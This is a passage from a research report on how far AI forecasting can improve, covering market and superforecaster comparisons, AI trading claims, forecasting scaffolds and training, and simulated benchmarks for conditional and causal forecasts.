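This result is weak evidence for a low limit on predictability, because the system relied heavily on market trackers. A system that starts with the market's forecast and changes it little will be about as accurate as the market, however predictable interest rates are. The test also covers few decisions, because it went back only to November 2024 and the Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year.

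Good Judgment argues that people can do better than the market here. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* adds that superforecasters were more accurate than Polymarket on central bank decisions on days when both gave forecasts. The comparison covers far fewer decisions than forecasts, and someone who is right about a decision one day is usually right about it the next.

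Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' and Polymarket's forecasts for 16 races on the day before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Alaska was still undecided when the company published its figures. If the Democrat won there, superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.086 and Polymarket's 0.101. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

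A few races produced most of that lead. In Iowa, superforecasters gave the Democratic winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%, which accounts for about two-fifths of the 0.015 gap. If the Republican had won there, the gap would have shrunk to less than 0.004. Superforecasters were also more confident in the Democratic winners in Ohio and Michigan. Races on the same day tend to swing together, so the 16 races are closer to one test than to 16 independent tests. A forecaster who leaned slightly towards the Democrats everywhere would have looked skilful in several states at once.

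Statistical models also did well. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found that, for most of the campaign, markets were no better than models using polls and other indicators. Markets did better near election day, as the polls went out of date. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that on the eve of the vote, Morris's own model gave the Democrats, who went on to win the Senate, a 79% chance of doing so, and the two main markets gave them about 76%.

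This is much like what Goel and colleagues found in 2010, and it modestly supports a low limit on how accurately elections can be predicted. Superforecasters' results against Polymarket suggest a higher limit, but they come from an interested party and cover few independent events.

### Trading profits

The most dramatic evidence that forecasting can get much better comes from people who sell AI forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the founder of Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio whose gains don't depend on the overall market rising.

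Alexander believes both claims, but they come from selected cases, because founders whose bots lost money have little reason to talk about it. Fair evidence would cover every bot that started trading in a given month, including those that lost all their money.

Even honest profits can come from speed rather than better judgement. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents when a company publishes sales figures that make the event 90% likely. The first trader to read the figures can pay 40 cents for a contract worth 90. A superforecaster who reads them an hour later would also say 90%, so both would get the same Brier score, but only the trader makes money.

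An AI can also do this in hundreds of markets a week. A person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out what to bet, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying the money by about 57,000. A trader who gained 2% per round and reinvested everything would get there in about 550 rounds, or fewer than three a day over seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this return, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

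Traders also don't have to beat the best forecasters to profit. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders produce the market's accuracy and that the majority's losses fund it. A bot of ordinary skill could earn a lot from that majority. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, distinguishes forecasting skill from trading profit in The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

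Some traders on prediction markets profit from secret information. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes insider trading on the site as rampant. This also makes it harder to interpret tests in which an AI fails to beat the market. If an officer who knows the date of an attack has already moved the price, an AI can't match that price, however skillfully it uses public documents.

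### The value of cheap forecasts

AI can make forecasts much more useful by making them faster and cheaper, even if it never becomes more accurate than people. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system read 212 sources and answered 7% in five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. Their agreement doesn't show they are right, and nobody can check until 2040. But hiring a team of superforecasters for a question like this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

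At $8 per AI forecast, a ministry could forecast 100 possible threats every week for a year for about $41,600. The same money might pay human forecasters to answer one or two questions. Without AI, most of those threats would have no forecast, only an official's guess. In *Automated Oracle*, accelxr expects forecasts this cheap to be built into other software, for example to help control AI agents.

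Speed can matter even when accuracy is the same. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper that compared Kalshi's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions with the New York Fed's survey of the large dealers it trades with. Jared Dean Katz, a co-author, said the two were about equally accurate, but Kalshi reacts to news almost at once, while the next survey may be six weeks away. Goel and colleagues doubted that most decisions need instant updates. That seems right for a decision about a new product, but much less so for the response to a cyberattack that spreads within hours.

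A hundred cheap forecasts from one AI system can all contain the same mistake. If the system underestimates how fast AI is improving, for example, it may give probabilities that are too low for every threat that depends on AI, and running it again each week won't reveal the error. A ministry could spend some of the money it saves by using AI on human forecasters for a sample of the questions, and look for a pattern in where they disagree with the system.

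## Whether forecasting skill can be improved separately from general capability

Developers have tested capability bundling by trying to improve forecasting on its own. They build software around existing models and train models on questions that have already resolved. Both methods work, but the lead over general-purpose models is small, probably about six months of general progress.

### How closely forecasting follows general ability

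Karger and colleagues found that ForecastBench scores had a correlation of −0.68 with users' ratings of chatbots and −0.67 with the amount of computation used in training. Both correlations are negative because lower Brier scores are better. On their fitted line, ten times as much training computation goes with a Brier score about 0.028 lower.

That line reaches the superforecasters' score at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. But the 95% interval runs from about 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁸, a factor of almost 900, so the line is little use for estimating when models will match superforecasters. The p-value of 0.046 suggests that the comparison included only about nine models.

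Correlations of this size are normal among AI tests. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares 17 benchmarks and reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. The comparison is rough because Epoch correlates rankings rather than scores, but forecasting seems to follow general ability about as closely as most other skills do.

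These correlations don't establish bundling. Karger and colleagues tested ordinary chat models with no extra training in forecasting. In the earlier model, F = g + s, they all had an s near zero, so their scores could only reflect g. Such a sample would show a strong correlation whether or not specialised work could raise s. Height and weight are correlated across people, but an adult can gain weight without growing taller. To find out whether forecasting can improve separately, researchers have to take one model and try to improve its forecasts.

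### What scaffolds add

In early 2025, Wilson and Bash, who help run the Metaculus bot tournaments, concluded that the base model was the most important factor in a bot's performance and that scaffolding, the software built around the model, gave only marginal gains. As GPT-4o aged, one of their own simple bots that ran on it fell from 4th place in the third quarter of 2024 to 17th in the next quarter and 44th, second to last, in the one after that. Wilson and Bash noted that their evidence was limited because few contestants had put a good scaffold on o1, OpenAI's expensive reasoning model.

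By autumn 2025 most contestants had good models, and scaffolding choices made a much larger difference than before. In Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, 34 of the 39 developers who replied used a frontier model. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the five best scaffolded bots that season beat a plain version by 5 to 11 peer points per question. Metaculus equates this gain with about nine months of base model progress, but says in *FutureEval* that it holds "only on top of the right model", so a clever scaffold can't bring an old model up to the frontier.

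Nine months is probably an overestimate for a typical good scaffold. The five best bots in any season lead partly because of luck, and selecting them after the season counts that luck as skill.

Winning bots used about 1.7 separate research sources on average, and the others used one. Bots that searched repeatedly, using the results of each search to choose the next, tended to beat those that searched once. Most winners also averaged several forecasts, corrected them for known biases and capped extreme probabilities. Ordinary care explained some of the remaining difference. For example, one developer lost about $500 in prize money because of a bug in handling a rare question format.

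### Inside a forecasting pipeline

Cassi uses a scaffold like this. Murphy describes a similar system in enough detail to follow step by step. Suppose the question is whether a government will fall by March.

1. A controller chooses the tools for this type of question, such as web search for politics or price histories for shares.
2. The model receives the question, along with the market price if there is one. For questions about published statistics, it receives the past frequency of such events instead.
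3. The model picks an action, such as running a search or opening a page. In backtests, a second model removes results that contain later information.
4. The model updates its running note and then picks another action.
5. When it is confident, or runs out of steps, it submits a forecast. Software keeps this between 2% and 98%.
6. The system repeats the whole process from scratch several times and combines the answers.

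Murphy also tried combining the answers with a supervising model, as Bridgewater's system does. It did worse than taking a simple average.

Another test measured the value of research tools. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, replayed 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026 to 12 models, which could read only the news available on each date. Searching, reading and running calculations made all 12 more accurate. GPT-5.5's Brier score fell from 0.698 to 0.564. (These scores add up the squared errors over every possible answer, so they are much higher than ForecastBench's.)

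The table combines the two sets of results. Index points are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Part of the system | Measured effect | Useful outside forecasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Search and other research tools | Helped all 12 models in Forecast-Dojo | Yes, for almost any agent |
| Running note | +3.0 and +2.0 index points with two Gemini models, −0.4 with GPT-5.4 | Yes, for long tasks |
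| Averaging several attempts | Improved as attempts were added | Yes, where answers can be combined |
| Market price | Large gain on market questions | No |
| Past frequencies | Almost none for the full system | Rarely |
| Correction for biased probabilities | No clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro | A little |

Apart from the market price, which comes from human traders, the most helpful parts of forecasting scaffolds are general agent technology, and the parts specific to forecasting add little. This partly supports bundling, because forecasting scaffolds improve mainly when search tools and agents improve. But using an existing search tool to forecast elections doesn't make the tool better at finding unpatched servers. The spillover from forecasting work to other capabilities is small as long as scaffold builders borrow general technology and don't invent it.

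### Learning from resolved questions

Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. For forecasting, the reward can be the Brier score with its sign reversed. Suppose a model answers a question four times, with 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, with an average of −0.155. Training makes the reasoning that led to 70% and 90% more likely, because those answers scored above average, and makes the reasoning that led to 40% and 60% less likely.

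A single question provides very little information, because a 90% answer may have been overconfident even if it scored well. Over thousands of questions, overconfident answers lose more than they gain, because forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

A detail of the usual method, called GRPO, upsets this. GRPO also divides each difference from the average by the spread of the rewards in the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that this can move the target. Training then aims at a probability for each outcome proportional to its true probability divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome happens. For a yes-or-no question with true probability q, where the model's answers cluster around p, the target works out at roughly

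qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

If the true chance is 80% and the model's forecast is already 80%, the training target is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. Once the forecast reaches 94%, the target rises to 98%, so training pushes a forecast that was correct towards certainty.

The same thing happened in practice in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, the model gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event. Without the division by the spread, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model began to mix Chinese with English and produce gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both. The later reinforcement learning projects described below also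 leave out the division.

### Five training projects

Turtel and colleagues started with a model that had 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones, and included recent headlines with each question. They used each question only once, in date order, because a second pass taught the model the outcomes instead of how to forecast.

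In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided yes-or-no questions for most of their training, because a model can get half of those right even with bad reasoning. They turned about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. More than 40% of the questions they had selected still contained the answer, and training on uncorrected questions made the model worse. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct low-confidence guess earned so little. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

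The forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions. Mantic describes the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. Separate research agents first collected the evidence, and the model learned only to turn it into a probability.

Forecast-Dojo trained a model with 30 billion parameters to imitate the research and forecasts of one with 235 billion, instead of using rewards. AlphaBet, from an overlapping team, went back to rewards but included the search itself in training. It also asked the model about each event on several dates before the outcome, so each event provided several training examples.

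| Project | Model's parameters | Score before and after training | Comparison on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 0.215 → 0.190 | OpenAI's o1 0.202, market 0.151 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | Improved in accuracy and Brier score | Better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b |
| Thinking Machines (higher is better) | About 120 billion | 38.6 → 45.8 | Slightly above Gemini 3 Pro |
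| Ye and colleagues (Forecast-Dojo) | 30 billion | 0.924 → 0.749 | Equal chances for every answer 0.771 |
| Ye and colleagues (AlphaBet) | 106 billion | 0.731 → 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.624 |

Every project improved its model, which is good evidence that s can be raised. Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The Forecast-Dojo student started out worse than someone who gives every answer the same probability, and ended up only slightly better. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. A model trained on questions about late 2025 could have learned how some events that spring turned out, so its score may be too high. Turtel and colleagues prevented this by testing only on questions after the training period.

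The gains also don't always carry over to new settings. Ye, Zhang and colleagues applied the method of Chandak and colleagues to AlphaBet's starting model and gave it search tools. The model improved on one benchmark, but its score on the other worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 (lower is better), and it searched less than the untrained model. A rival team ran that test, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also notes that nobody had tried the original model in expert tournaments or with real money.

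Training improved AlphaBet's starting model more than a scaffold did. The model's score fell from 0.731 to 0.671 with Murphy's scaffold and to 0.626 with AlphaBet's training (lower is better). A good part of the gain from training came from asking about several dates per event, since the same events with one date each gave 0.668. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome (0.072) and smallest in the last three days (0.017). This trend is encouraging for early warning, though nobody has shown that it continues for forecasts made years ahead.

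### Lightning Rod's small models

The Turtel paper makes the boldest claim for small specialised forecasters, that a 14-billion-parameter model can match or beat frontier models. Three of the five people who wrote it work at Lightning Rod Labs, which has a commercial interest in promoting its forecasters. The company also wrote the 100,000 extra questions, using a proprietary method.

The trained model's advantage over o1 is real but small, and some of it came from averaging seven runs. Without the averaging and the extra questions, the best version scored 0.199, close to o1's 0.202. Both were much less accurate than the market. The trained model still made $52 in simulated one-share bets, compared with $39 for o1, because a model can profit without being more accurate than the market overall.

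Murphy provides an outside check on the company's larger model, Foresight-32B, which was among the leaders on ForecastBench in April 2026. In one round from November 2025, its Brier Index was 69.3, while a formula that used market prices and past frequencies, without a language model, scored 70.8. The difference isn't significant, so Foresight-32B may be no worse than the formula, but this result is no evidence that it's better.

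### Whether the training spills over

Training on forecasts might also make a model better at other things, including dangerous ones. The clearest side effect so far is a harmless one, better calibration on other tasks. Chandak and colleagues found that their model's calibration improved on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, which involve no forecasting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, an earlier version of the same work, also reports fewer invented facts. Better calibration makes a model more reliable without giving it new knowledge, but a more reliable agent is also more useful to an attacker.

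AlphaBet's training also somewhat improved the model's searching, which is a more general skill. Ye, Zhang and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training, and gave each set to other models. All of these other models forecast better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. So roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from better judgement about probabilities, and a fifth from better research.

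Learning to predict the results of their own actions does seem to make agents more capable. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which models learn to predict what they will see after an action, such as the page that follows a click, and concludes that this can improve an agent's reasoning and decisions. The finding may not carry over to forecasters, which predict outside events such as elections and court rulings. But it does suggest that training for advice, which requires predicting the effects of actions, would improve general capability more than training for forecasting would.

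Chandak and colleagues hope that larger-scale training might improve how models reason about uncertainty, seek information and update beliefs, which they call long-standing challenges for general intelligence. Someone worried about dangerous AI should see this prospect as a drawback, because the same improvements could make models more dangerous. A direct test would compare a model's scores on hacking and long autonomous tasks before and after forecasting training. The projects above measured forecasting, search and calibration instead.

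### Dependence on larger models

Small forecasting models depend on larger models more than their size suggests. Chandak and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3, a much larger model than their forecaster, to write their questions and Llama-4-Maverick to filter them. Turtel and colleagues started from a model that had been trained on 800,000 examples of a larger model's reasoning, and they used OpenAI's o3 to remove test questions whose headlines revealed later events. The Forecast-Dojo student model learned by imitating a model nearly eight times its size.

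Forecasting accuracy also depends on what a model can read. Supplying relevant news raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models that Chandak and colleagues tested. Mantic's model gained about 7 points from training when it had the company's research and tools, but only 3 without them. The trained model without research never matched the untrained model that had it.

*OpenForecaster*, a post about the work by Chandak and colleagues, calls training data the primary bottleneck. Larger models ease this bottleneck by writing many questions cheaply, and their questions get better as the models improve. The team used a stronger model, at about ten times the cost, to write validation questions and kept around 40% of its output, compared with 7% of the cheaper model's training questions (the two figures count somewhat different things). General progress therefore raises s as well as g. But a small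 forecaster made this way will usually arrive after the frontier model that helped make it, so it can't give much of a head start on frontier capabilities.

### Where a formula is enough

Some forecasting needs no language model, so it carries no risk of making one more dangerous. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) gave four language models without search 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a human crowd or a statistical model. They measured how much the models' answers improved the existing forecasts.

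On their own the language models did badly. The best had a Brier score of 0.0946, compared with 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after correction for bias. Combining the two brought the error down to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35%. A worse forecaster can help if its disagreements tend to point in the right direction. Let d be the model's forecast minus the existing one, and e the existing forecast minus the outcome. If the combined forecast moves a fraction λ of the way towards the model, the best choice and the resulting gain are

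λ = −E[de] / E[d²]

gain = (E[de])² / E[d²]

where E means the average over many questions. If E[d²] is 0.04 and E[de] is −0.01, the combined forecast should move a quarter of the way towards the model, and the Brier score improves by 0.0025. That is about the size of the gain in the study. If the disagreements have nothing to do with the errors, E[de] is zero and the model should be ignored, however confident it sounds.

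The benefit depended on what the model was added to.

| Existing forecast | Questions | Brier score alone | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical models, economic series | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |
| Statistical models, weather | 78 | 0.1501 | 0.1500 |
| Statistical models, share prices | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 |

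On weather questions, standard statistical methods did everything the language models could. On share prices, neither method did much better than answering 50% every time, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. On questions that markets or crowds had also forecast, the combined forecast gave the language models a weight of about 0.20 where few people had taken part and 0.03 where many had. Showing a model the existing forecast first roughly halved the value of its answer, so a ministry that wants a second opinion should ask the model before showing it the market price.

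The gain was similar on 1,173 later questions, but the interval included zero. These were modest models with no access to news, so the results understate what a 2026 frontier system would add. Even so, results for Murphy's formula suggest that strong systems can also struggle to improve on simple methods. The formula's index was 69.9 across two autumn 2025 rounds of ForecastBench, and neither Cassi nor xAI's Grok did significantly better. Murphy's own system beat the formula significantly, by 3.4 points, but it was run later as a backtest with a newer model, while the others had forecast live.

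Forecasting formulas need a long historical record or an active market. A health ministry can use them to forecast seasonal flu, but they are little help in forecasting the first AI-assisted attack of its kind. The forecasts that are easiest to improve separately from general capability are mostly ones for which governments already had good tools.

### The lead in months

One rough estimate of s from these results comes from dividing an improvement on ForecastBench by the usual rate of progress there, which Bastani and colleagues put at about 0.016 Brier points a year. The gain of almost 0.01 from Cassi's last step, its review against the market price, equals about seven months of progress. The gain from Murphy's running note with Gemini 3.1 Pro, converted back from index points, equals about nine months.

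Another way to measure the effect of scaffolding and training is to compare dates. ForecastBench's trend line projected parity in November 2026, but scaffolded systems reached it in July, four months early. AlphaBet's starting model came out in July 2025, and training raised it to the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out seven months later, in February 2026.

| Evidence | Gain in months | Main weakness |
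|---|---|---|
| Best scaffolds, Metaculus, autumn 2025 | About 9 | Only the season's five best bots |
| Running note, Murphy | About 9 | No gain with GPT-5.4 |
| Cassi's last step, ForecastBench | About 7 | Needs a market price |
| Parity ahead of the trend, ForecastBench | About 4 | The trend's own interval ran from December 2025 to January 2028 |
| AlphaBet's training | About 7 | Measured from a mid-sized open model |

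These gains overlap, so adding them up would count some of the improvement twice. AlphaBet's seven-month gain is relative to its own starting point, not to the best general models. On the same 230 events, GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary research tools scored 0.554, well ahead of AlphaBet's 0.626 (lower is better). Small trained forecasters have mostly caught up with general models that were already available. They may make forecasts cheaper, but they haven't yet made better forecasts available sooner.

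Good scaffolds on frontier models have improved forecasting separately from general capability, bringing it forward by between four and nine months. Six months is a reasonable middle figure for short-range questions with plenty of news. The gain is probably smaller for questions without a market price, and there is no basis for an estimate for questions several years ahead.

A larger lead might come from training a frontier model on resolved questions, which the company that owns the model is best placed to do. Mantic says larger models are its next step. The gain would probably be smaller than for AlphaBet, because stronger models have fewer systematic errors to correct. Murphy's results offer some support for this: correcting Gemini 3.1 Pro's probabilities had no clear benefit, and the running note did not help GPT-5.4.

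## Conditional forecasts, causal forecasts and strategic advice

Specialised work on AI forecasting has mostly improved predictions of what will happen, but a minister choosing between sanctions and talks needs to know what each would lead to. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some other event happens. A causal forecast estimates how an outcome would change if somebody deliberately changed one thing. Researchers have tested both far less than ordinary forecasting, and the results are mixed.

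### Accurate forecasts and bad advice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems estimate the chance of war under three policies.

| | Do nothing | Open talks | Impose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of war | 12% | 9% | 15% |
| System A | 17% | 14% | 20% |
| System B | 12% | 15% | 9% |

If the minister does nothing, B's forecast is exactly right and A's is five points too high, so B's expected Brier score is better by 0.0025. But a minister who trusts B will impose sanctions and raise the chance of war to 15%, while one who trusts A will open talks and lower it to 9%. A leaderboard of ordinary questions would therefore rank B above A, even though A is the better adviser. Tiwari and colleagues similarly caution that the gains from their method of combining forecasts are in accuracy, "not downstream decision quality".

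Yes-or-no questions can also hide errors that matter for planning. A forecast of 5,000 measles cases and one of 5 million both imply that cases will pass 1,000, but a health ministry would respond to them very differently. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) collected numerical forecasts from about 30 models for quantities whose growth accelerates and may then stop, such as epidemics and hyperinflation. At long range, more capable models did worse because their high-end estimates extended the growth too far. In a strategy game, scoring the same forecasts as yes-or-no answers made the more capable models look better instead of worse.

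In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the rise in Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, then gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high. Missing context explains some of these failures, since many of the tests used unlabeled numbers. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

### How a shared cause misleads

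A correct conditional forecast can still be bad advice for the minister. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats, then in opposition, win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if a Democratic win would do the economy no harm, because a slump that began before the elections could both help the opposition win and last into 2027.

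The table puts invented numbers on this, using 1,000 imagined versions of the same country.

| | Opposition wins | Bad economy follows | Government wins | Bad economy follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump already under way (400) | 320 | 208 (65%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| No slump (600) | 180 | 27 (15%) | 420 | 84 (20%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 235 (47%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

A bad economy follows 47% of opposition wins and 28% of government wins. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and a voter who treated them as advice would vote to keep the government. But an opposition win makes a bad economy five percentage points less likely, whether or not there is a slump. Bad economies follow opposition wins more often because 64% of those wins happen during a slump, compared with 16% of government wins.

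To estimate the effect of the election itself, one has to give both results the same mix of slumps:

P(bad economy | do(opposition wins)) = 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 15% = 35%

P(bad economy | do(government wins)) = 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

Here "do" means somebody sets the result, as in an experiment, instead of just learning it. The gap changes from 19 points against the opposition to 5 points in its favour.

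Real elections have many shared causes, such as wars, oil prices and scandals. People at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones, so a system could make a forecast for every combination of the relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team. One AI forecast cost Alexander $8, so covering all the combinations would cost about $8,200.

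This works only if the list of factors is right. A shared cause that nobody thought of still distorts the answer, and so does adding the wrong factor. For example, if the forecaster also holds fixed business confidence after the election, and the new government's policies affect that confidence, the comparison removes part of the effect the voter wanted to know about. At least one company already tries something like this method, but according to Alexander there are no studies of how well it works.

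### The record on conditional questions

FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts. Prediction markets rarely offer them, partly because the market has to refund every bet when the condition doesn't come true.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. He doesn't say how large the gap was. The experts he interviewed expect gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether current systems are better than the average smart person, but they think top superforecasters are still ahead. The Institute is working on an experiment that should give a better measure in early 2027.

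Results from the first ForecastBench paper fit this account, as models did especially badly at estimating the chance that two events would both happen. The chance of A given B is the chance of both divided by the chance of B, so a system that misjudges the chance of both will usually misjudge the conditional probability too.

Telling models to reason through conditional probabilities didn't help either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment on 100 ForecastBench questions in which only one prompt had a significant effect. That prompt, which a superforecaster had written around conditional odds, made Brier scores worse by 0.023. The questions were ordinary ones, and the models are now old.

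### Rerunning a simulated world

After a government imposes sanctions, nobody can see how the same year would have gone without them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulations that researchers can stop, copy and restart. In 2017, the agency that had sponsored the forecasting tournaments had already proposed scoring people on reruns of the strategy game Civilization.

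The test has four steps.

1. A simulator runs to a chosen point, and the researchers save its state.
2. Software writes a report on the situation and its history. The model receives this report and the questions.
3. The simulator continues from the saved state 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 300 of these replays, its true probability is about 30%.
4. For a causal question, the researchers change one thing and run another 1,000 replays from the same state.

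For most yes-or-no questions, the score is (f − q)², where f is the forecast and q is the share of replays in which the event happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0.04 when the true chance is 30%. Unlike an ordinary Brier score, this score doesn't depend on how the event happened to turn out.

Lee and colleagues used three simulators, all of which supplied ordinary questions. Micropolis is an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, FreeCiv is a clone of Civilization, and Starsim models the spread of disease.

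The conditional questions came from FreeCiv, where five computer-controlled civilisations compete. A model first forecast an event, such as whether one civilisation would have more cities than another. It then received one true fact about the next 30 turns, for example that a civilisation had lost at least three cities, and forecast again. The right answer was how often the event happened in the replays where that fact was true.

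The causal questions came from Starsim. In one simulated town of 5,000 people, 431 had caught a disease by day 20. Models had to estimate how many more would catch it by day 40 if the town vaccinated half its people on day 21. In replays of the simulation, the median number of new infections was 1,669 without vaccination, 863 with a quarter of the town vaccinated, 388 with half and 55 with 90%. Models gave five percentiles for their estimate and were scored against the full spread of replay results.

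The researchers tested 24 general-purpose models without scaffolds, and asked for the lowest reasoning setting where a model offered a choice. The table shows nine of the models. Lower scores are better in every column, but the causal scores are on a different scale from the rest.

| Model | Ordinary, Micropolis | Ordinary, FreeCiv | Conditional, FreeCiv | Causal, Starsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.178 |
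| GPT-5.5 | 0.045 | 0.130 | 0.094 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.045 | 0.153 | 0.112 | 0.329 |
| o3 | 0.050 | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.404 |
| Claude Fable | 0.052 | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.509 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.076 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.046 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.768 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.076 | 0.193 | 0.123 | 1.013 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.073 | 0.131 | 0.120 | 1.819 |
| Simple baseline | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.064 | 2.864 |

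The baseline for yes-or-no questions is how often the same kind of event happened in other cities or games. The models didn't have that information, so doing worse than the baseline is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. In Micropolis, 17 of the 24 models beat the baseline, but none did in FreeCiv, on either ordinary or conditional questions.

Micropolis also included 940 questions about rare events, such as disasters, whose true probability averaged 1.5%. Every model overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%, though more capable models did so less. Real-world tests can hardly detect this error, but a government that got such forecasts for many possible disasters could spend heavily on the wrong disasters.

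### Right direction, wrong size

On the conditional questions, the models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Where the new fact changed the true probability by more than five points, between 86% and 94% of their revisions went in the right direction. But on average the revised forecasts were no better than the first ones, and only 7 of the 24 models improved overall. For example, if the true conditional probability is 50% and a model moves from 40% to 70%, it has moved in the right direction, but its squared error has risen from 0.01 to 0.04.

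The models did worst when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, such as lost cities when the question was about the number of cities. Without those questions, the average revision was a slight improvement.

The models' poor starting forecasts were a bigger problem than their poor revisions. Someone who knew each event's true overall probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015, far better than any model. These results therefore weaken the explanation that models don't understand what a condition is, and they don't show that conditional questions are harder for AI than ordinary ones.

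The models did better on the causal questions. All 23 that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and 22 did better than they would have by reusing their own forecasts for a town without the vaccine. Converted to infections, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an error of about 40 beyond what chance made unavoidable, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for DeepSeek V3.

Lee and colleagues point out that these scores still don't measure how well a model estimates an effect. The minister in the earlier example needs that kind of estimate, the difference between the outcomes of two policies. Suppose a model forecasts 300 infections too many both with and without the vaccine. It gets a poor score, but its estimate of how many infections the vaccine prevents is exactly right. Another model might forecast infections in the vaccinated town perfectly but badly misjudge the unvaccinated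 one. It would get a good score even though its estimate of the vaccine's benefit was wrong.

The vaccine questions also avoid the election example's problem of a shared cause, because the prompt states how the disease spreads and what the vaccine does. The model has to work out the consequences of these rules. On the questions without vaccination, textbook equations that used only numbers from the prompt beat 17 of the 24 models.

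An earlier pilot came closer to the harder task. In a June paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) changed a FreeCiv civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold, without telling the models what effect this would have. All nine models did somewhat better when they knew about the change, but the paper presents this only as a demonstration.

### From simulations to the real world

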